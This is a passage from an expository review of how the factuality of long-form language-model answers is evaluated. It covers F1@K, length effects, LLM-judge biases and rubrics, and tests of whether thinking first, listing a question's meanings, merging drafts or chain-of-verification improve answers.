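A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for under 3%, while the results didn't settle the rest. Claims from ELI5 answers were longer than those from biographies, averaging 12 words instead of 7, and harder to confirm. A search can confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship, but it may not show that the victory "solidified" his reputation. This is a serious weakness when testing whether reasoning improves answers, because reasoning might mainly improve the links between facts.

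### Combining accuracy and detail

An answer with one correct claim has perfect precision, so evaluators often combine precision with a measure of how much the answer says. Let N be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that evidence supports, which is also the answer's detail level. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, give the usual formulas:

P = S/N

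R_K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0.

P is factual precision. R_K stands in for recall, because nobody can list every fact that a good answer might include. R_K rises until the answer has K supported claims, and further claims don't increase it.

Suppose answer A has 9 supported claims out of 10, and answer B has 28 out of 40.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
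| F1@K with K = 30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| F1@K with K = 9 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

With K = 30, A's recall is only 9/30, and B wins easily. With K = 9, both have full recall, and A wins on precision. The winner changes between K = 11 and K = 12. For each kind of question, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers. This gave 11 for a collection of ChatGPT conversations, where A would win, and 21 for ELI5, where B would win. Adding models that make more claims per answer could raise K and change the winner, even if A and B stayed the same.

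The choice of K also affects the scores of real models. On LongFact, a set of questions requiring long factual answers, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178, according to *HalluLens* (2025). *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100 and asks models for as many details as possible. That may suit an encyclopedia entry, but someone who wants a simple explanation of jellyfish probably doesn't want 100 facts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per answer and averaged 43.5, while an earlier version wrote 16 and averaged 56.0. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the checker.

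These formulas also ignore relevance. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when asked about Leon Wildes, correctly called him an immigration lawyer, then wrote a long series of true statements about immigration law. Such an answer would score well on both precision and detail. An evaluator can catch this by having a judge read the whole answer. Evaluators can also avoid depending on K by reporting precision and detail level separately.

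### How length affects accuracy

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of length on precision by asking GPT-4o for answers of about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, using otherwise identical prompts. In biographies of 183 people, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. So if thinking first led GPT-4o to write 100-word biographies instead of 200-word ones, precision could rise by about two points even if the thinking didn't make it more accurate at a given length.

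Min and colleagues also found more errors later in biographies, and suggested that early errors cause later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by putting a mistake into the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and having the model continue. Precision in the later sentences barely changed, at 91.2% after the mistake and 90.8% after the original sentence. The amount of preceding text didn't matter much either. A 200-word section about a person's career was about 92% accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words about their early life.

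The amount the model had to write about one topic did matter. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when GPT-4o wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on each separately. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its more reliable knowledge first and then adds less reliable details. This fits the results, although they come from one model and the researchers could not directly observe its knowledge.

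The test with wrong dates slightly eases the concern that a false statement in a model's notes will spoil several sentences of its answer. But little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, while a mistake about how a jellyfish's nerves work could affect most of an explanation.

### Judges and win rates

A judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. A tie often counts as half a win, in which case 50 wins and 10 ties in 100 comparisons give a win rate of 55%. A judge can consider clarity, relevance and order, which claim checking does not measure.

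Human judges are slow and may not know the subject. Krishna and colleagues used mostly computer science graduate students, who took about two minutes per pair of answers and often couldn't tell whether a technical answer was correct. Language models are much faster, but the order of the answers can affect their verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), model judges favoured the answer they saw first on every criterion. On overall quality, they gave the same verdict in both orders only about 70% of the time. Evaluators therefore usually run each comparison in both orders.

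Length can also sway judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges picked the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The winners were 13 or 14 words longer on average. Those extra words may have contained something useful, so this result alone doesn't prove a bias.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding some answers with words that add nothing and cutting others short. Three of the five judges tended to prefer padded answers to the originals, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals. All four of these judges still chose a complete answer over a shortened one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise missing content.

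In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Yet two small models favoured length slightly less than people did. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, but warns against assuming the same result for other tasks or instructions. Because the results vary this much, evaluators need to check the judge they use, ideally by padding some of their own test answers.

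A model acting as judge may also favour its own answers. Xian and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each gave their own answers higher win rates than the other two judges did. This bias matters less when both answers come from the same model, as they should in a test of chain-of-thought prompting, but a judge from another developer is still safer.

### Rubrics and agreement with experts

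A rubric is a list of criteria that an expert writes for each question, and the judge marks whether the answer meets each one. For the jellyfish question, the criteria might be that the answer corrects the false premise about nerves, explains how signals reach the muscles, and doesn't suggest that some hidden organ acts as a brain. Unlike F1@K, a rubric can penalise an answer for omitting the most important point. However, writing a rubric for every question takes expert time, and longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria unless some criteria penalise padding.

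Four studies compared language-model judges with experts. *PRBench* (2025) used expert-written rubrics for professional questions, and *QuArch* (2025) used questions about computer architecture. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared pairs of research reports, and *InsightPro* (2026) scored research ideas. The table gives the result for one judge from each study. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

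| Study | What they judged | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Whether an answer meets each criterion (kappa) | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *QuArch* | Whether an answer is correct | 89.4% | 90.9% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Which report is better | 68% | 58% |
| *InsightPro* | Quality of an idea (correlation) | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The judges agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. This is a strong result for correctness but less impressive for preferences, since two people choosing between reports at random would agree 50% of the time. The comparison of reports also used only ten pairs. Low agreement is common for long texts, and *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) had already found that expert annotators frequently disagree.

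Adding more judges may not help. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and Nutanong (2026) had 26 models and three trained examiners grade 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The graders largely agreed on ten answers. On the other five, one examiner read the grading rules differently from the other two, and 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the majority's range. No model reproduced the minority reading, so the models' agreement would make the grades look more certain than they are.

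### What a fair test must hold fixed

A fair test of whether thinking first improves a long answer uses the same model with and without thinking, and keeps the question and any documents the same. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one mixes the effect of thinking with the effects of every other difference in their training.

The answers should also be about the same length. An evaluator can ask for a specific number of words, as Zhao and colleagues did, and check that the model complied. But if thinking helps a model find more that is worth saying, a word limit could hide a real improvement, so the test is worth running both with and without a limit. If the advantage appears only without the limit, the evaluator still has to find out whether the extra words are useful.

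At least one version of the test should also keep the total computation equal. A model that thinks for 3,000 tokens before writing a 200-token paragraph could instead write 16 such paragraphs, although choosing the best one would take some further computation. Comparing a paragraph written after thinking with one written without thinking shows whether thinking helps. To find out whether thinking is a good use of the tokens, the first paragraph should be compared with the best of about 16 written without thinking.

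The judge or claim checker should receive only the final answer, as in Chen and colleagues' use of VeriScore. If the reasoning is included, a claim that the model rejected there could count as an error, and a long chain of thought could raise the score from a judge biased toward length. When a prompt leads the model to put its steps in the answer itself, the evaluator should leave them in, because the user would have to read them too.

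## Does asking a model to think first improve a long answer?

Telling a model to think before it writes a long answer has usually helped little, and in some tests it has made the answers much worse. More specific instructions have worked better. For example, when a question has several meanings, a model that first lists each meaning with its answer can write a more complete paragraph. Most of these experiments used models without built-in reasoning, many of them from 2022 to 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

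### Planning a reply before writing it

Nearly all the datasets that Sprague and colleagues used had short answers. The exception was BiGGen Bench, which calls for free-form replies to questions about reasoning, several kinds of mathematics, planning and other skills. They had each model either reply at once or plan its reply first, and they removed any question that told the model to think step by step. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw only the reply and scored it from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that scored 4 or 5.

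| Model | Reply at once (%) | Plan first (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.3 | 91.4 | +12.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.1 | 78.7 | +11.6 |
| Phi-3 Small | 63.0 | 69.7 | +6.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.5 | 73.9 | +5.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.8 | 61.6 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.0 | 86.0 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.9 | 78.9 | +2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.1 | 70.1 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.5 | 64.7 | +0.2 |
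| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7 | 66.5 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 79.9 | 74.3 | −5.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.7 | 70.3 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 69.9 | 46.2 | −23.7 |

Nine models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. The average change is +0.8 points and the median is +2.0. The average is lower largely because of one model, Qwen 2 7B, and would be +2.7 without it. That model may have had trouble separating its plan from its reply.

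Sprague and colleagues fairly call the overall improvement mild, but it varied a great deal between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gained about 12 points, as much as many models gain on logic puzzles. The strength of the model doesn't explain the variation, since Qwen 2 72B was one of the best at replying directly but lost 5.6 points when asked to think first. The scores aren't adjusted for length, so some of the larger gains could come from longer replies.

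The small average gain is surprising because BiGGen Bench includes mathematics, where chain-of-thought prompting normally helps most. Sprague and colleagues suggest that planning may not be enough to bring out a model's ability to reason. A simpler explanation is that the direct replies probably contained the reasoning already, so a plan added little. This is a common weakness of baselines that rely on asking a model to answer directly.

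### Prompts that ask for thoughts

Two other experiments found large losses. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a prompt asking it to write its thoughts and then its response, each after a fixed phrase so that a program could keep only the response. On AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 user requests, a judge compared the model's responses with those of a GPT-4 model. The win rate, adjusted for length, fell from 24.9% without the prompt to 17.3% with it.

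The researchers also tried a more specific prompt, which told the model to write a draft and evaluate it before giving its final response. This did slightly worse still, at 16.4%.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran a similar test on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They told the model to plan its response between two tags and then respond. They used WildBench, a creative writing test, and AlpacaEval with a different judge. WildBench has 1,024 requests, and the judge rates each response from −100 (much worse than GPT-4's) to 100 (much better). In the creative writing test, a judge scores 96 story chapters from 0 to 100.

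| Model | Test | No thought prompt | Thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 24.9 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard (win rate, %) | 20.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 42.0 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | WildBench (−100 to 100) | 16.3 | −14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Creative writing (0 to 100) | 59.4 | 54.8 |

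The larger model won about half as often on AlpacaEval when asked to think first, so size doesn't explain the smaller model's loss. *Thinking LLMs* attributes the loss to training, since developers have worked hard to make these models good at responding directly but have done very little to make them write useful thoughts first. This explanation fits the later finding that training a model to think can reverse the loss.

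Splitting the output into thoughts and a response may also contribute to the worse results, because the judge sees only the response and the model may leave out something it has already written in its thoughts. The prompt in *Thinking LLMs* also asked for a comprehensive and detailed response, so it changed more than whether the model thought first.

Planning raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on BiGGen Bench by 2 points, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 20 points. Prompt wording and question types may explain part of this, but the scoring probably matters too. If planning lowered every reply that deserved a 5 to a 4, the BiGGen score would stay the same, because both count as a success. The same change could lose many comparisons on AlpacaEval, where each reply is compared with one from a strong model. The BiGGen result therefore can't rule out that planning made good replies slightly worse.

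### A gain on common misconceptions

In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) found that a chain of thought raised the success rate of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 61.0% to 73.0% on 200 questions from TruthfulQA. These questions invite common misconceptions, and an answer counted as a success if a judge found it both truthful and informative. The model also gained 5.6 points on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

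These answers are short. In one run of 200 questions, the direct answers averaged 31 tokens, about a sentence or two. Such an answer usually makes one main claim, and the most familiar claim is often false, so it is clearly useful for the model to reconsider that claim before answering. Requests on AlpacaEval seldom invite this kind of mistake. The jellyfish question does, and thinking briefly about its false premise first could improve the whole explanation.

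The 12-point gain also depends on a single judge, Llama 3.3 70B. Sun later had other models judge the stored answers. Direct answers passed 61.1% of the time under the original judge but only 39.4% under GPT-6 Astra. For another method, in which the model criticised and revised its answer, the change of judge turned a gain of 3.1 points into a loss of 3.9. Sun could not recover the chain-of-thought answers, so nobody knows whether they would keep their advantage under another judge.

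### Listing what a question could mean

A general prompt to think first doesn't specify what the model should think about. In *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering*, Amplayo, Webster and colleagues (2022) instead specified a step for questions with more than one meaning. They worked mainly on ASQA, a dataset of such questions, and used worked examples to show the model how to sort out the meanings before writing an answer.

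One of their examples is the question "When did movies start being made in color?" The answer depends on what counts as a colour film. Edward Raymond Turner shot test footage in colour in 1902, but the first feature film made entirely in three-strip Technicolor came out in 1935. Amplayo and colleagues compared three things that a model could write before its paragraph:

- A sentence on the ambiguity, which explains that the answer depends on whether "in color" means any type of colour or three-strip Technicolor.
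- Question-answer pairs, which ask about the first film with any type of colour and the first feature in three-strip Technicolor, and give a date for each.
- A list of facets, which shortens the pairs to "any type of color: September 1, 1902" and "three-strip Technicolor: June 13, 1935".

They call these steps query refinements. The sentence only identifies the meanings, but the pairs and the list also give an answer for each one, so the model only has to combine the answers into a paragraph.

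The prompt contained five exemplars, each with a question, a refinement and a long answer. Amplayo and colleagues prepared 100 candidates, 20 for each of five types of ambiguity. The types include questions whose answer changes over time and questions with a name that could refer to several things, such as an album and a television series. For each new question, a program selected the five candidates with the most similar questions and put the closest match just before the new question.

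The combined score, DR, is the geometric mean of the two measures from the ASQA tests:

DR = √(ROUGE-L × Disambig-F1).

The first measures shared wording and the second completeness. The table shows the results for PaLM 540B.

| Written before the answer | Exemplars | Words in answer | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random | 75.5 | 31.1 | 18.6 | 24.0 |
| Nothing | One of each type | 62.1 | 31.3 | 22.8 | 26.7 |
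| Nothing | Most similar | 66.3 | 33.2 | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| Sentence on the ambiguity | Most similar | 63.6 | 33.6 | 23.9 | 28.3 |
| Question-answer pairs | Most similar | 41.9 | 32.3 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| List of facets | Most similar | 62.4 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 29.6 |

Replacing random exemplars with better ones raised the score from 24.0 to 27.6 without any intermediate step. Having the model write a list of facets first raised it to 29.6, so the list added 2.0 points. Comparing 29.6 with the random-exemplar score would overstate the list's effect as 5.6 points, because 3.6 of those points came from the better exemplars.

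The gain is small and doesn't come from longer answers. When the model listed facets first, its answers were slightly shorter than those with no intermediate step. When it wrote question-answer pairs first, its answers were 24 words shorter on average and still contained more of the expected facts. Writing a sentence about the ambiguity helped less, which suggests that, beyond identifying the several meanings, it helps to answer the question under each one before writing the long answer.

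The benefit depends on the model. Compared with random exemplars, using selected exemplars and a list of facets raised Disambig-F1 from 14.5 to 18.0 for PaLM 62B but only from 9.2 to 10.0 for PaLM 8B. A small model can learn to write a list of facets without knowing the facts that belong in it.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did slightly worse with the list of facets and selected exemplars than with random exemplars and no intermediate step. Its DR fell from 28.2 to 27.2, and its Disambig-F1 fell from 25.0 to 23.4. Without the list, it had already nearly matched PaLM's best score for completeness, and with fewer words. It may already have learned to cover several meanings, in which case the list would add little. Amplayo and colleagues say they don't know whether its training included questions like these.

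### Whose list of meanings?

A model can also lose points by drawing reasonable distinctions that differ from the dataset's. For a question about what to call animals that live in water, ASQA's reference distinguishes aquatic animals in general from marine animals, which live in salt water. PaLM instead grouped the animals by whether they have gills, lungs or both, and wrote about fish, marine mammals and amphibians. Its answer overlapped with the reference less than half as much as the answer from a model trained on ASQA.

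Amplayo and colleagues told PaLM how ASQA divided up each question. DR rose from 29.6 to 38.4, more than four times the gain from having the model write its own list. Choosing what to cover evidently matters a lot for this score. But part of the 8.8-point gain comes from knowing what the benchmark rewards, which a person asking the question might not care about.

Amplayo and colleagues also tested questions that need elaboration and don't have a fixed set of meanings, such as where the term "shooting brake" comes from. They took these from another dataset, AQuAMuSe, whose reference answers are Wikipedia passages. To measure completeness, they generated questions from the reference answer and checked whether PaLM's response contained the answers. The score was 10.3 with random exemplars and rose to 11.5 with question-answer pairs, 12.2 with a sentence of explanation, and 12.5 with a list of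 facets.

This is closer to an ordinary explanation, and the three steps all seem to help. But the exemplars changed along with the steps, and there is no result for the exemplars alone. On ASQA, better exemplars accounted for more than half of the apparent gain, so the same could be true here.

### When the model has documents

*Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines a list of meanings with documents from Wikipedia. One of its questions, "Which country has the most medals in Olympic history?", could refer to gold medals or all medals, and to the Summer or Winter Games.

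The system first retrieves more than 200 passages and selects the most relevant. The model reads these and writes a list of more precise questions with answers. It can then search the passages again for each of these questions and divide it further, which produces a tree. A pruning step removes branches that are off the subject. For a question about who will host the 2022 World Cup, for example, it should remove a branch about the host in 2018, even if its answer is correct. The process normally stops at ten valid branches, and the model then writes a paragraph from the remaining branches and passages.

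Kim and colleagues used the same InstructGPT model that had performed slightly worse with a list of facets. The table shows how much each part contributed on ASQA.

| What the model has before it answers | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor a list (baseline) | 36.0 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| A list of meanings | 35.1 | 25.6 | 30.0 |
| Documents | 37.3 | 30.5 | 33.7 |
| Documents and a list | 39.6 | 31.1 | 35.1 |
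| Documents and a tree | 40.0 | 32.4 | 36.0 |
| Documents and a pruned tree | 39.7 | 33.7 | 36.6 |

Documents alone raised DR by 4.2 points, while a list alone raised it by only 0.5. That small gain roughly matches Amplayo and colleagues' finding that a list did not help this model much when it answered from memory. With documents, the list added 1.4 points, but mostly by bringing the wording closer to the reference. Disambig-F1, which tracks the facts more closely, rose by only 0.6.

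The tree and the pruning together added another 2.6 points of Disambig-F1. This gain is more convincing, but the full process can take almost 20 model calls per question, while the simple list needs only a few. Kim and colleagues also tried ordinary chain-of-thought prompting in pilot tests and found no improvement. They suspect sorting out the meanings requires outside knowledge, which reasoning can't supply.

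Models can also quote or cite documents. In *CoTAR* (Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024), the steps before the answer help the model attribute its statements to the right passages. *CoTAR* compares three kinds of step: copying out the relevant phrases from each passage, writing a sentence on how each passage answers the question, or only naming the relevant passages. It tests each kind with each of three citation styles, in which the answer cites its sources for individual quoted phrases, for whole sentences, or by passage.

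The table shows GPT-4's results on QuoteSum, a set of questions with source passages and human-written answers that mix quoted and unquoted text. Each row compares results without an intermediate step to results with the step that matches the citation style. Both scores are averages of several measures.

| What the answer cites | Answer quality, without → with the step | Citation quality, without → with the step |
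|---|---|---|
| Quoted phrases | 75.1 → 75.9 | 77.8 → 81.9 |
| Sentences | 72.0 → 74.6 | 75.8 → 79.1 |
| Passages | 71.8 → 72.0 | 68.3 → 67.7 |

Asking the model to think first improved its citations more than its answers, except when it cited by passage. The largest effect was on how accurately the model quoted its sources. When GPT-4 first wrote out the relevant phrases, 89.9% of its quotations matched the passage they cited, compared with 81.2% when it answered directly.

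The steps helped GPT-4 quote its sources, but there is little sign that they made its answers more accurate. For answers with sentence citations, ROUGE-L rose by 5.2 points and accounted for most of the gain in the average. A separate model also judged whether each answer was factually consistent with the reference. That score rose in three of the nine combinations and fell slightly in the other six.

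One version of Mistral 7B, a smaller model, was trained to answer directly, and another to copy out phrases from the passages first. In one example, the reference answer was that GPI means "general paralysis of the insane". The version that answered directly gave this meaning and two others from the passages, a policy institute in Georgia and a residence index. The version that copied out phrases selected only the medical meaning. This counts as an improvement here, but on ASQA an answer that drops the other meanings could lose points, so whether the intermediate step helps depends on what the person asking wants.

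### Outlines

An outline is a natural first step in writing an explanation of several paragraphs. *FoRAG* (2024) uses one to answer questions from web documents. The model chooses a way of organising the answer, writes an outline based on the question and the documents, and then expands the outline into the full text. These answers are significantly longer than direct answers, so any comparison between the two has to allow for length.

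*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) compares seven systems for writing long texts. Those that build a structure in stages scored higher on measures of the outline than those that generate text directly. But the averages come from only three to six samples per type of writing, with no significance tests, and the paper treats the link between a better outline and a better text as a hypothesis.

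The best evidence on planning comes from a related task, summarising documents. A summary resembles an open-book answer because the model must select material from a source and put it in order. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested GPT-4.1 on eight datasets that included news, dialogues, scientific papers and chapters of novels. They compared a plain request for a summary with a prompt that contained cues for reasoning step by step and a prompt that had the model first write a short plan covering the subject area, goal, style and most important information.

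Neither planning nor step-by-step reasoning had a clear advantage. Their summaries were about as close in meaning to the human references as most others in the study, but scored low to middling on factual agreement with the source. The plain prompt did well on both measures. When Yuan and Zhang added two exemplars, the plain prompt scored higher than all eight reasoning strategies on similarity to the references.

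These results come from a single run per document and rely largely on automatic scores. The reference summaries are short, averaging about 20 to 290 tokens depending on the dataset, so there may have been little to organise. An outline could matter more for an answer of several pages. But for answers of a few paragraphs, planning made little difference on average, both on summaries and on BiGGen Bench.

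### Why a list can help when free thinking doesn't

A long answer may already contain most of the reasoning a model would produce if it thought freely before answering. *Thinking LLMs* notes that a model without a thought prompt can still reason inside its response, because its earlier training taught it to. Lei and colleagues observed this on mathematics questions with thinking turned off. If the model would write the same steps anyway, moving them into a hidden section does not improve the answer and may remove explanation that is useful to the reader.

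Listing facets before answering changes what the answer covers. A model asked when films started being made in colour may begin with 1902 and fill the rest of the paragraph with details about Turner's invention. If it first lists both 1902 and 1935, the answer is more likely to include both dates. PaLM's answers became shorter while including more of the expected facts, which supports this explanation.

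But part of the apparent advantage comes from how the tests score answers. Disambig-F1 checks for answers to a fixed list of precise questions, and listing facets is a direct attempt to reproduce that list. AlpacaEval and WildBench instead measure which response a judge prefers overall. A person who only wanted to know about Technicolor might prefer a paragraph without Turner, and no measure on ASQA would detect that preference.

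Another difference is that Amplayo and colleagues gave PaLM five solved examples of the step they wanted, while the thought prompts only described it. Thought prompts might do better with examples of useful thoughts, as chain-of-thought prompts did on the puzzles about assigning people to tasks. A fair comparison would test free thinking against a list of facets on the same model and questions, with exemplars for both, and judge the answers in the same way.

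More structure is not always better. In *ThinkPatterns-21k*, Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on several styles of thinking. Training on breaking a request into parts made a 32-billion-parameter model worse, while training on an unstructured monologue helped models of all sizes. GPT-4.1's plans for its summaries were also structured, but they included general matters such as style and goal. The list of facets contained specific facts for the answer, which may be why it helped more.

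For the jellyfish question, this suggests that a short list of checked facts, like those in the experiments on recall, would help more than a general plan with headings such as "senses" and "movement". The model would probably cover those topics anyway.

### How much still applies

The evidence on ambiguous questions comes mainly from PaLM and InstructGPT, both from 2022. The thought prompts that did badly were tested on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, from 2024. The newest model in any comparison between a plain prompt and thinking or planning first is GPT-4.1, from 2025, which has no built-in reasoning. Even Sun's 2026 study used Llama 3 for its main result.

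The losses from thought prompts are the least likely to carry over to current models. They probably arose because nobody had trained the earlier models to write useful thoughts, which developers now train their leading models to do. The gain from listing a question's possible meanings may also have shrunk, since it had already disappeared for InstructGPT, an early instruction-trained model. Current models are probably better at detecting ambiguity, though they may still choose meanings the user did not intend.

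Steps that add information about the task are more likely to remain useful. The question alone doesn't show whether a user wants exact quotations, or wants every possible meaning covered instead of just the most likely one. Supplying documents should also remain useful, at least for facts that a model can't reliably recall.

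## Does checking or combining drafts help?

Combining several drafts can make a long answer more complete, and checking a draft's claims one at a time can remove many of its errors. The clearest gains are in models released in 2024 or earlier. There is less evidence on newer models, and it is less favourable. Neither method reliably catches an error that a model makes every time.

### Voting on short answers

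A model that samples its tokens at random can solve the same problem in several ways. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses this variation to improve accuracy. Its method, self-consistency, has the model write several chains of thought for one question and takes the most common final answer.

Suppose five chains of thought for the cafeteria problem end in 9, 27, 9, 3 and 9. The answer 9 wins with three votes, although two of the five chains went wrong. In general, if m chains end in the answers a_1 to a_m, the method picks

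argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a),

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if chain i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise. The vote ignores the reasoning itself. It works when correct chains arrive at the same answer and the mistakes scatter.

With 40 chains per question, self-consistency raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gains on common-sense questions were smaller, from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA. Weighting the chains by the probability the model assigned them made no difference. The drawback is that the model has to write 40 solutions instead of one.

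### Why paragraphs can't vote

Forty drafts of a paragraph about jellyfish would all be worded differently, so each would get one vote. The facts in them would differ too. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) sampled short biographies from five models. GPT-4o's biographies contained 24 claims on average, and a set of drafts about the same person contained about 2.7 times as many distinct claims as a single draft. The ratio for the other models was between 2.6 and 3.2.

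A claim that appears in only one draft may be false, or it may be a true detail that the other drafts left out. Wang and colleagues noted that self-consistency could extend to open-ended text if there were a good way to measure whether two texts agree. Later methods either use a model to make that comparison or break the drafts into smaller pieces that can be counted.

### Choosing one draft

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) had a model write eight drafts, then gave it all eight in a new prompt and had it select the one most consistent with the rest. In one example, the drafts were lists, no two of them identical, and the model chose the list whose items appeared most often in the others.

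With PaLM 2-L, selecting one of several drafts did about as well on GSM8K as counting votes (90.2% against 90.4%). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, 67.7% of the selected drafts were truthful, compared with 62.9% of randomly chosen ones. GPT-3.5 gained less, rising from 80.6% to 82.5%.

Universal self-consistency also brought summaries of government reports slightly closer to the human references, but asking for the most detailed draft instead of the most consistent one helped more. The score for shared words was 38.5 for a random draft, 40.2 for the most consistent and 42.4 for the most detailed. This measure may reward longer summaries, but the scores give no reason to think that agreement is the best basis for choosing a draft.

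More drafts do not always help. Using 16 drafts instead of eight lowered accuracy on GSM8K, and Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting.

### Merging what the drafts share

Choosing one draft discards anything useful in the others. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, instead built a new answer from the parts that recur. Their method has four steps:

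1. Split every draft into sentences.
2. Group sentences that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Drop any group with fewer sentences than a set threshold.
4. Give the longest sentence from each remaining group to the model, which combines them into one answer.

Suppose all five drafts about jellyfish mention a network of nerves, three mention a ring of nerves around the bell, and one claims that each tentacle has a small brain. With a threshold of two drafts, the method keeps the first two points and drops the third. Despite its name, the method works with whole sentences, because splitting 50 drafts into atomic claims would have cost too much. It therefore has to keep or drop the whole sentence even when only part of it is true.

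The table shows results for ChatGPT on ASQA, with 50 drafts for each question. The first score is the share of expected short answers that appear word for word. The second, like Disambig-F1, uses a reading model to find them.

| Answer | Length relative to one draft | Exact matches (%) | Reading-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1.0 | 37.1 | 29.3 |
| The longest draft | 1.5 | 37.8 | 28.8 |
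| Universal self-consistency | 1.0 | 37.9 | 29.7 |
| Random sentences, merged | 1.8 | 41.5 | 29.4 |
| Random groups, merged | 1.5 | 42.6 | 31.8 |
| Atomic self-consistency | 1.8 | 44.1 | 32.2 |

Universal self-consistency barely beat a single draft, and Thirukovalluru and colleagues found that the model usually picked the first draft in the list. On ASQA, atomic self-consistency gained 7.0 points on exact matches and 2.9 on the reading-model score. Merging randomly chosen groups, regardless of how many drafts agreed, gained 5.5 and 2.4 points, so most of the benefit came from pooling varied material rather than from agreement between drafts.

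On ELI5, the merged answers covered 21.4% of the main claims in the reference answers, compared with 18.7% for one draft, but they were also more than 50% longer. Neither this measure nor the two in the table penalises false statements. When merging drafts on ASQA, the model was also instructed to add any missing details, so some of the content may not have come from the drafts.

Agreement between drafts mattered much more on QAMPARI, whose questions have lists as answers and where wrong items do lower the score. A single draft scored 15.4 on a combined measure of precision and recall, random groups scored 9.8, and atomic self-consistency scored 19.5. Counting how many drafts contain an item seems most useful when many items are wrong. Most of the improvement came from the first 20 drafts, so the method didn't need 50.

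### Checking a draft with separate questions

A model can also check a single draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced chain-of-verification, in which the model writes a draft, writes questions that test its claims, answers those questions, and uses the answers to revise the draft.

In one example, a draft listing politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The model generates a question about where each person on the list was born, answers Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, and removes both.

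The model should answer these questions without seeing the draft, because a model that has just read "Bloomberg, born in New York" is more likely to repeat the mistake. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of the method on biographies written by Llama 65B. The first put the questions and answers in one prompt with the draft, the second answered each question in its own prompt, and the third added a step that compared each answer with the draft before revising. The last two columns are estimates because they come from multiplying the average precision by the average number of facts.

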